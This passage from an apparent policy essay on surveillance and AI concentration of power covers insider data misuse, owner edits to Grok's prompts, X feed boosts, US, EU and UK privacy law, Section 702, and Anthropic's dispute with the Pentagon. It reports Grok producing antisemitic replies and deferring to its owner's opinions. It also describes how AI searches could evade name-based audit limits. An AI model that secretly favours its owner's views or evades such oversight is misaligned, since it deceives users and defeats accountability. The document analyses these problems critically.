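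The known cases are also unusually conspicuous. Steffman, Mohrer and several officers told their targets what they had seen, often to frighten or impress them. Some made thousands of searches. An officer who looked up an ex once, gave "investigation" as the reason and kept quiet would almost never appear on a list of known cases. An official who used the information for blackmail would have to tell the victim, who would have good reason to keep it secret.

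Comparing two independent checks would give a better estimate of the number of abusers. Suppose a review of the logs found 40 abusers and a separate survey of victims found 30, with 10 people on both lists. The log review would have found a third of the abusers identified in the survey, which suggests that the 40 it found are a third of a total of about 120. This method works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. None of these organizations has published such a comparison.

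### Grok's instructions

An owner has less need to break into a system. Elon Musk owns both X, formerly Twitter, and xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions publicly on X. In 2025, outsiders detected several changes to what Grok said.

In February, when users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, its displayed reasoning included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. The company removed the instruction.

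On May 14, Grok began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The term refers to a false claim that the country's white farmers face an organized campaign of extermination. Musk, who was born there, had often complained about the treatment of white South Africans. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

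Musk had complained that Grok repeated the views of the mainstream media, and on July 4 he announced that it had improved. Within days, outsiders could read new instructions in Grok's published prompts, telling it to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well supported. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about political incorrectness.

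Four days later, xAI gave a fuller explanation, blaming a code update that had changed Grok's instructions for 16 hours. According to the company, these instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people, which led it to imitate extremists. The historian Angus Johnston objected that in one of the best-known exchanges, Grok had brought up the antisemitism itself, with nothing bigoted earlier in the thread. His objection to the claim about imitation is fair, but it doesn't suggest that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. The company had good reason not to want this, since it was trying to win advertisers and government contracts.

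The May change is harder to explain as an accident, since somebody wrote an instruction about one political topic. It is unknown whether Musk asked for it. An employee who wanted to please him could have written it without being asked, and the February explanation describes something similar.

### Searching for the owner's opinion

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Other people got similar searches when they asked about immigration and abortion.

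Willison found no instruction to do this in Grok's system prompt. He guessed that Grok used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own because it had inferred that it belonged to xAI, which Musk owned. xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction not to base answers on the beliefs of Musk or the company.

This case worries me more for what it suggests about the limits of published prompts than as evidence of bad intent. If the explanation is right, nobody told Grok to defer to its owner, and reading the prompt would not have revealed that it did. People noticed because Grok listed its searches. A model that had learned Musk's opinions during training could have deferred to them without looking them up, and its list of searches would not have shown it.

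In September 2025, The New York Times tested for less obvious changes by putting 41 political questions to different versions of Grok, using xAI's published prompts. By July 11, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Grok told one user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was polarization fed by misinformation. Musk called this answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok named low birth rates, one of Musk's favorite themes.

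That is the clearest public example of an owner changing a chatbot's political answers to suit himself. It isn't obviously an abuse, since Musk announced the change in a post and every company decides how its chatbot should behave. He would say he was correcting a bias. But users who had missed the post could not have known that he had intervened.

In November 2025, Grok's answers began describing Musk as fitter than the basketball star LeBron James and as one of the greatest minds in history. Musk said users had manipulated the chatbot with misleading questions. Some had, but such exaggerated praise would have attracted attention anyway.

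### X's feed

In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was angry because President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had reached more people than his own. According to its anonymous sources, about 80 engineers worked on the problem, and they changed the software behind X's feed to multiply the ranking of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had received more than normal exposure and said that faults in the system had been suppressing them.

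The next month, Twitter published part of its recommendation code. Readers quickly found a label that marked Musk's posts, next to labels for Democrats and Republicans. Engineers said they used these labels only to measure the effect of changes, and then removed them. The label is consistent with Platformer's report but doesn't prove it, because the published code did not show a boost to Musk's posts.

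Outsiders found a simpler kind of interference that August. Links on X to the New York Times, Reuters and X's rivals, such as Facebook and Bluesky, took about five seconds longer to open than links to other sites, a delay anyone could measure with a stopwatch. The Washington Post confirmed the delay with its own tests, and X began removing it the same day.

A boost is harder to measure from outside. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic compared Musk's posts with those of other prominent accounts before and after July 13, 2024, the day he endorsed Trump. They found that views of his posts rose by 138 percent and reposts by 238 percent, far more than for the other accounts. X might have changed its algorithm that day, but users may also have become more interested in Musk, because a gunman had just tried to kill Trump and Musk had become one of the most important figures in the campaign.

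The best evidence of political effects comes from a field experiment that Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026. In the summer of 2023, they paid nearly 5,000 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some opinions to the right. Users who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Their party loyalties did not change.

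Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. If so, an owner's influence could last even if later rules forced the company to offer a neutral feed.

The experiment can't show that Musk designed the feed to do this. Software that promotes whatever gets people to react may favor conservative activists without anyone intending it. In a study published in 2021, before Musk bought the company, Twitter's own researchers found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they examined. The 2023 experiment is also weak evidence about later versions of the feed. French prosecutors have been investigating whether X manipulated its algorithm, and police searched the company's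 Paris offices in February 2026, but the search does not establish that it did.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues came closer to testing what an owner could do on purpose. Shortly before the 2024 election, they used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party up or down. They did this without X's help and without adding or deleting posts. After ten days, people's feelings toward that party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

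### Other companies

Most of the known cases involve Musk's companies, partly because he argues with his own chatbot in public, but there are similar claims about others. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook, to avoid harming conservative sites, had adjusted a planned change to its news feed so that it hurt left-leaning sites such as Mother Jones more than the engineers had first intended. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly approved the plan. Facebook said it had not intended to affect individual publishers. Mother Jones lost traffic, but it could not have traced this to a decision at Facebook without a leak.

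In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to create pictures of people after the chatbot drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where that made no sense. Nobody has shown that the tuning served one person's interests, but it was another hidden decision that came to light only because the results were ridiculous. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, which benefits the Chinese government, and that government requires companies to censor.

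### Who holds the evidence

An employee who misuses data leaves traces in a log that someone else owns. This deters misuse if the employer reads the log or the public can. Much of the police misuse discovered recently was found through search records that cities released, and misuse would be harder to detect in a department that stopped releasing them.

The log is much weaker protection against the person in charge of it. Steffman ran the department that should have audited him, and ByteDance's auditors did the spying themselves. At the FBI, the deputy director has to approve the most sensitive searches, such as those for political candidates. Dan Bongino, who took that post in March 2025, declined to be interviewed for the inspector general's review. Also in March 2025, the FBI told its internal audit office, which already had more than a dozen vacancies, that it would lose its assistant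 director and become part of another division. The inspector general couldn't yet say whether this had weakened the office.

An owner can change a chatbot without leaving any trace that outsiders can see except its answers. The known changes to Grok came to light because they were crude. It talked about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball. When Velez and colleagues gave an assistant milder hidden instructions, its users hardly noticed, so those changes would not have led to a case report.

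Published prompts help, as they did in July 2025, but readers have to trust that the company is running the version it published. Prompts also don't show what a model learned in training, which is where a secret loyalty would be. Repeated tests like the one by the Times can usually show only that the answers changed, not who wanted them to. xAI didn't name the employee it blamed for the change of May 14, and any records that could identify them belong to xAI.

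## What the law forbids and what it permits

Nearly all the insiders in the known cases broke a law, or at least their employer's rules. A police chief has no lawful reason to search for his ex-girlfriend's car 600 times. People with more power may not need to break any rules. An agency chief can often buy data instead of demanding it, announce a new use for records the government already has, or search a foreign intelligence database that also contains Americans' messages. In the United States, the owner of a chatbot has even more freedom.

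### The Privacy Act of 1974

In the mid-1960s, advisers to the US government proposed a National Data Center to combine records from many agencies. The plan was dropped after hostile hearings in Congress. Watergate and the exposure of COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign against political groups, revived the fear of central files. According to Brookings, Senator Sam Ervin, the main sponsor of the Privacy Act, wanted "limits upon what the Government can know about each of its citizens."

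The Act forbids federal agencies from disclosing a record about someone without that person's written consent, unless one of 12 exceptions applies. One exception covers officials in the same agency who need the record to do their jobs. Another covers any "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Agencies write their own lists of routine uses and publish them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

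Brookings explains how a government could build a central database this way without breaking the Act. One agency would announce a new system for preventing fraud, and the other agencies would each announce a routine use that let them send their records to it. The public could comment on these notices but not veto them. Opponents could argue in court that preventing fraud isn't compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected, such as treating patients, but courts have accepted disclosures that help an agency fulfill its mission.

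The Act has other gaps. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it would cover Ana Reyes, the invented laundry worker in Tulsa, but not her husband, whose visa has expired. It also covers only records that an agency retrieves by a name, number or other personal identifier, which is how clerks found files in 1974. An AI system could instead search for "veterans who mention gambling debts" and return a list of people. If an agency searched a collection only this way, it could make the untested argument that the Act didn't apply to that collection.

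The remedies are weak. People can win damages only if they suffered "actual damages" and the agency broke the Act intentionally or willfully. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that "actual damages" means financial loss. The case began when two agencies compared the records of about 45,000 pilots with Social Security files and learned that one pilot had HIV. The disclosure caused him distress but no financial loss, so he could not recover damages. Officials who deliberately break the Act commit a misdemeanor with a maximum fine of $5,000. The Act doesn't expressly let courts order an agency to stop sharing records, which is partly why the lawsuits against DOGE also relied on a more general law about how agencies make decisions.

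### Singling out critics

The Privacy Act bars agencies from keeping records of how people use their First Amendment rights, such as speech and protest, unless a statute allows it, the person agrees or the record is relevant to an authorized law enforcement activity. The ban applies even to the CIA. A list of the president's critics would violate it unless officials could present the list as law enforcement.

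Other laws forbid using such a list. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for lawful speech, and it is a crime for a president or White House staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit a particular person. But someone who claims that prosecutors singled them out must show that the prosecutors left similar people alone, and the evidence is usually in the government's files. If a tax agency used AI to audit every journalist who had criticized the president, each audit could look legitimate on its own.

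Criminal law is also weakest against the most powerful officials. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Their staff have no such immunity, but a president can pardon them for federal crimes.

### From bank records to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. For most searches the police need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In the 1970s the Supreme Court created a large exception called the third-party doctrine. It held that people who give information to a bank or a phone company cannot expect it to stay private, so the government can obtain it without a warrant. Applied strictly today, the doctrine would cover most of what people do on their phones.

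The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that the government needs a warrant to demand at least seven days of such records, because they reveal so much and people can't realistically live without a phone. It left open whether the government also needs one for shorter periods.

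The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question on June 29 in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to provide data on every phone within 150 meters of the bank around the time of the crime. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 meters and logged its position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Okello Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. The Court rejected both arguments in a 6-to-3 ruling. Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that the ruling does not ban geofence warrants.

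These decisions protect people mainly against prosecution, because the usual remedy for an illegal search is to keep the evidence out of a trial. Yet the trial judge in Chatrie's case admitted the evidence despite thinking the warrant was unconstitutional, because the police had acted in good faith. If an official instead uses the information to blackmail or expose someone, there may never be a trial at which that person can object.

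### Buying what would need a warrant

A 1986 federal law forbids phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government, except in certain cases. It doesn't stop them from giving many of those records to other companies, and it doesn't cover most data brokers. A weather app can therefore sell its users' location data to a broker, which can sell the data to an agency. Agencies say they don't need a warrant to buy it because *Carpenter* concerned data that the government had forced a company to produce.

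Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by a writer at the Brennan Center, describes the military's purchases of commercial data. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon has confirmed that it buys commercial data, but not how much.

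The intelligence agencies' own advisers have criticized such purchases. In January 2022 a panel reported to the Director of National Intelligence on commercially available information, and the government published a declassified version of the report in June 2023. The panel found that this data now covers nearly everyone and includes details that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all. It observed that the government could never have made billions of people carry tracking devices, but smartphones had achieved the same result. It warned that someone could use the data for blackmail or harassment, and found that the agencies did not fully know what they were buying. The panel also considered the data valuable for intelligence work and noted that foreign governments can buy it too.

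*Chatrie* weakens the agencies' legal argument for buying location data but does not settle the question. The Court based its decision on how revealing the data is and on the user's claim to it, and neither changes when an agency buys the data. But the police in that case used a warrant to compel Google to hand over data, and the Court has not ruled on purchases. An agency can also argue that people who accept an app's terms have agreed to the sale, though the Court was skeptical of a similar argument about Google's users.

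For now, the limits on purchases are mostly internal. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that its staff needed special approval to search its purchased data on phones in the United States, and had received that approval five times in two and a half years. A 2024 policy for all the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data. But as Just Security explains, the policy lets each agency decide whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information and which safeguards to apply. In June 2026 President Trump replaced President Biden's rules on the use of AI for national security. His memorandum requires respect for civil liberties but leaves the details to a later framework.

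In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying certain kinds of data that they would need a court's permission to demand. The Senate never took it up. A bipartisan bill with similar provisions, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending, but it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

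### What Section 702 collects

The FBI searched for protesters and political donors in messages collected under Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. It lets the government target any foreigner abroad who may have foreign intelligence, which includes information related to US foreign affairs. The government doesn't have to suspect the target of wrongdoing.

Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's national security program, described the two methods of collection in testimony to the Senate. Agencies can give a company such as Google an email address and receive every message to or from it. They can also scan traffic on the internet's main cables for a target's address. A special court approves the rules once a year.

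There were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 89,138 in 2013. When the government last disclosed how many communications it collected, in 2011, the total was about 250 million a year. Goitein estimates that it is now close to a billion, which would fit with collection growing in proportion to the number of targets. Nobody outside the government knows how many of these messages involve Americans, because officials have refused to provide even a rough estimate.

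Agencies may not target a foreigner as a way of spying on a particular American. Separate rules govern searches of messages they have already collected. In 2024 Congress wrote into law that FBI staff need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval to search these messages for an American's. Between 2018 and 2024 the law also required the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages in a small class of criminal investigations, but according to Goitein, the FBI never got one.

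### Searching without a name

Most of these limits apply only when someone enters a term that identifies an American, such as a name or an email address. The search then needs approval and leaves a record. If an analyst could ask an AI system who is organizing protests against a trade agreement, the system could read everything and return a list of Americans without anyone entering a name or email address.

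The campaign group Restore the Fourth (2026) raised this problem in March, after reports that the Pentagon wanted to use AI on Americans' data. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* concludes that a model can avoid the limits on reading specific Americans' information "by accessing all Americans' information." It adds that AI could weaken the rules that protect Americans after collection. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and analysts have to request the name if they want it. A model might infer the name from context, as models did with the anonymous interviews that Anthropic published. Agencies normally have to delete messages after five years unless an official certifies that the messages have intelligence value. A model could write justifications for keeping them faster than any official could check them.

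Cost would not prevent this. A billion messages a year, at an average of 300 words each, would come to about 400 billion tokens. At the price of the small Google model used in the earlier calculation, reading them all would cost about $40,000. Classified computers cost more, and some of the collected material is not text, but an intelligence agency could easily afford even a hundred times that amount.

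It is unclear whether agencies already do this. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, examines heavily redacted documents about automated tools that the NSA and CIA recently received approval to use on Section 702 data. It suggests that the tools resemble a modern search engine. Like the system that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, such an engine uses embeddings, so it can find the messages closest in meaning to an analyst's question. An analyst could then ask the protest question, but the comparison to a search engine is an informed guess.

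AI may not remove the limits altogether. Under the rules, any search of the data must be likely to find foreign intelligence or, at the FBI, evidence of a crime, so searching for ordinary protesters would still be a violation. It would be hard to catch, though, because a search without an American's name may not appear in the records that auditors check most closely. The FBI also receives messages from only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets, according to Lawfare, a national security law website. But the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center analyze the rest, and they can use AI too.

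The Texas Law Review article argues that the law should focus on whether a human can observe what an automated tool has done. This test sensibly distinguishes indexing a message from reading it. But it would work badly for an AI agent that read someone's messages and flagged a visa for cancellation, because the harm could occur before any official had read any of them.

### A lapse that changed little

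Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, mainly because of a dispute about who would control it. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. An Electronic Frontier Foundation article, republished by Techdirt, explains that this alarmed people because Pulte had used private mortgage data held by his agency to accuse several of Trump's opponents of fraud. They denied the accusations, and none led to a conviction.

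On June 11 the House rejected a short extension, 198 to 218. Nineteen Republicans voted against it, and only seven Democrats voted for it, although many Democrats had supported the law before. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and one of the law's strongest defenders, told Roll Call that giving Pulte such power was like putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old."

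The surveillance has continued under the court's March approval. Himes warned before the lapse that nobody had tested this arrangement in court. According to the Congressional Research Service, it will probably hold because the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire and preserves legal protection for companies that comply, and because the same court accepted a similar arrangement for an earlier law in 2008. The approval appears to run until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

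Pulte led the intelligence office only briefly, and negotiations have resumed. In November the intelligence director, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Himes and Senator Mark Warner want to restore it this year, while Senator Ron Wyden wants a warrant requirement first (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, which makes reform more likely after January. Himes gave this as a reason to hurry, saying that "it's going to be a very different 702" next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

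One plan is to attach the renewal of FISA Section 702 to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. More than 25 civil society groups objected on November 12 that this would avoid a proper debate. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4, still treats the question as open.

### What owners can do in the United States

The Privacy Act binds federal agencies, and the Fourth Amendment binds governments. Neither stops Meta from studying what a user tells Muse, or xAI from changing Grok's political answers. The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, but it has laws for particular kinds of data, such as hospital records, and some states have broader ones. The Federal Trade Commission can punish companies that deceive their customers, so an owner who reads users' messages after promising not to faces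 more legal risk than one whose terms of service allow it.

A chatbot's owner can probably change its opinions legally. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, and an owner would argue that it also protects a chatbot's answers. A law requiring political neutrality could create a different danger, because officials would have to decide what counts as neutral.

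### Purpose limitation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies. Under purpose limitation, one of its basic principles, new uses of personal data must generally be compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. To judge compatibility, an organization has to consider how closely the two purposes are related, what the people whose data it holds would expect, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect them. Using a clinic's appointment list to find someone's undocumented husband would fail this test.

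A government can still get around the principle by passing a law. The GDPR permits exceptions for purposes such as public security if they are necessary and proportionate, and judges can review whether they are. Police work has its own, looser data rules. Companies that break the GDPR's basic principles can be fined up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue, a much stronger penalty than those in the US Privacy Act.

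The EU's AI Act adds a list of banned practices, which took effect in February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that:

- manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause them significant harm
- exploit weaknesses related to age, disability or poverty
- score people's behavior and then treat them badly in unrelated areas of life
- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
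- build facial recognition databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet
- infer someone's political opinions or religion from biometric data such as their face

Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few serious purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need approval in advance from a court or an independent authority.

The bans have large gaps. A chatbot that quietly shifted its users' views on basic income by one percentage point might deceive them, but it would be hard to prove significant harm. Most importantly, the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it. The GDPR doesn't cover national security either. EU judges have ruled that governments can't avoid EU privacy law just by citing national security when they make phone companies store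 or hand over data, but national law largely governs what an intelligence agency does with its own systems.

Hungary tested these rules in 2025, when its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said this violated the AI Act. The government could reply that the Act's strictest rules cover live identification, whereas police could check photographs afterward. A huge crowd marched in Budapest anyway, and police said they would not take action against the marchers.

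The rules lead to quite different results for the same act:

| Act | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A police officer looks up an ex's car | Breaks police rules and often criminal law | Breaks purpose limitation in police data law |
| An agency demands someone's phone location from a company | Normally needs a warrant | Needs a basis in law and usually independent approval |
| An agency buys the same data | Agencies treat it as legal without a warrant | The sale often breaks the GDPR, but intelligence agencies may be exempt |
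| Agencies pool their records | Often legal with published notices and a "compatible" purpose | Needs a necessary and proportionate law |
| A government scores citizens and denies them unrelated services | No general ban | Banned, except for national security |
| An owner slants a chatbot's political answers | Probably legal | Banned only if manipulative and likely to cause significant harm |

### Britain's separate rules

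Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but its intelligence agencies have their own, lighter data protection rules. A minister can sign a certificate that exempts the agencies from many of those rules when national security requires it. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover them either. Privacy International complains that even when governments regulate AI, they keep exempting intelligence agencies.

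A British intelligence agency normally needs a warrant to hold a bulk personal dataset, issued by a minister and approved by a senior judge. But in 2024, after the agencies had lobbied for looser limits, Parliament created an easier procedure for data in which people have "low or no" expectation of privacy. Once a judge has approved a category of such data, the agency can usually add datasets to it without further approval. Publicly posted photographs might qualify, though facial recognition can make a million of them far more revealing than any single one.

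### The security case

Supporters of Section 702 say it has helped stop terrorist attacks, catch spies and document atrocities in Ukraine. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Outsiders can't check most of these claims, but even Goitein accepts that the law has produced useful intelligence about terrorists and hostile governments. She objects to its use against Americans, and the value of the whole program doesn't show how much of that value comes from searching for Americans without a warrant.

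Opponents of a warrant requirement argue that it would block harmless searches. If foreign hackers are attacking an American company, the FBI may want to search for the company's name so it can warn the company, but it would have no probable cause to suspect the company of anything. Warrants would also take time. If each of the FBI's 7,413 recorded searches in 2025 had needed one, judges would have received about 20 applications a day. Warrant proposals usually address some of these problems with exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent to the search.

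Adam Klein, a former chair of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, argues that the 2024 reforms are enough. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), he cited the inspector general's finding that improper searches had fallen substantially. This is progress, but the finding can't cover searches the FBI didn't record.

*Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government doesn't need a warrant to read what it already lawfully has, just as the FBI can get a suspect's returns from the IRS in a tax fraud case. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because for crimes unrelated to tax, the law generally requires investigators to get a judge's order before they can see someone's tax return, even though the government already has it.

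The surveillance court has repeatedly held that searching the data is not a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. A federal judge in New York disagreed in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, who had pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge. This was the first ruling of its kind, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and it is on appeal. As in Chatrie's case, the judge still allowed the evidence because the officials had acted in good faith.

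### Which limits would work?

Reformers disagree about whether to limit what data the government collects, limit how it uses the data or improve oversight. Restricting collection gives the strongest protection against misuse by a future leader, because the government wouldn't have the data. It also gives up the most intelligence. Goitein warns that if Congress tightens only one law, agencies can use a more permissive one or buy the data.

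Executive Order 12333, which governs most spying abroad, is one such alternative. It allows agencies to collect data in bulk without a specific target, and no court supervises that collection. Shortly before Section 702 lapsed, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill any gap. A ban on purchases would also leave brokers free to sell the same data to companies and foreign governments, unless Congress restricted the brokers too.

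A warrant requirement lets agencies keep the data but makes them persuade a judge before they search it for an American. This would have stopped the FBI's search for 19,000 political donors, assuming the FBI had obeyed. In April 2024 the House rejected such a requirement on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The proposed requirements would not protect foreigners. A warrant rule would work against AI only if it applied whenever a system picks out an American, whether or not anyone typed that person's name. Joel (2026) argues in *A Hybrid Role for the Court in U.S. Person Queries* that Congress also has options between a full warrant and the status quo.

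Better oversight is the least disruptive option. Goitein wants outside lawyers to argue against the government more often in the surveillance court, which usually hears only the government's side. Just Security proposes that agencies disclose how their AI models perform and show that existing privacy rules still work when they use those models. A practical test might be for auditors to plant records of invented Americans in a copy of the data and check whether a model names them when it shouldn't.

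But oversight depends on people whom the government can remove or ignore. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is supposed to review surveillance programs independently, has been in limbo since Trump dismissed its Democratic members, according to Reason's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026). Britain has had a similar problem under less combative governments. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security agency, had unlawfully kept people's data for years. It also found that the Home Office had failed to investigate despite warning signs, while ministers kept approving MI5's warrants.

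A warrant requirement seems the best compromise for data that the government has good reason to collect, because a judge is harder to replace than an auditor. It is less convincing for purchased data about people whom nobody suspects, and not buying that data would be safer. Someone would still have to notice when officials broke either rule. Between 2018 and 2024, the FBI ignored an existing warrant requirement.

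## Whether AI companies can refuse, and how control might be spread

If officials ignore a legal limit, the company that supplies their AI could still refuse to help them. Anthropic tried to keep two limits on the use of its Claude models by the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The resulting dispute is the best public test so far of whether a supplier can restrain a far more powerful customer.

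### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks targets without human control. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a good relationship under these terms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

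That fall the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He would be treating Claude as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential to it in the second.

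Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, then made the label formal on March 3. A day later Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

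Anthropic argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. In its February 26 statement, the company gave the example that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* calls mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. On weapons, the company made the narrower argument that current models are too unreliable.

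A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The Pentagon objected mainly to letting a company decide, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael also complained in his memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

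Both sides may have been sincere. The Atlantic reported in March that the talks had broken down partly over whether the Pentagon could use Claude to analyze bulk data about Americans. An official could believe that buying location records on millions of people and searching them with AI was neither illegal nor mass surveillance, but Anthropic wanted to prevent exactly this use.

### Two rulings under two laws

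Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. She found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Some of the evidence came from Michael's memo, which he wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the label. In it, he said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

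By then the government had backed away from its most alarming claim, that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Once the Pentagon has installed a model on its own systems, Anthropic can't change it or see what anyone asks it. The government argued instead that the company might build hidden restrictions into a future version.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label, 2 to 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this label rests on a broader 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. According to Reuters' *US appeals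 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas was concerned that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest a different kind of threat.

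Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, had called AI "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That is true of every supplier's AI. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other model of its kind, so Anthropic differed from other suppliers in whether officials trusted it.

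The two rulings are mostly compatible. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and a company can meet one law's definition without meeting the other's. The surviving label keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems, including those that contractors run. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and the order that stopped contractors from doing any other business with Anthropic.

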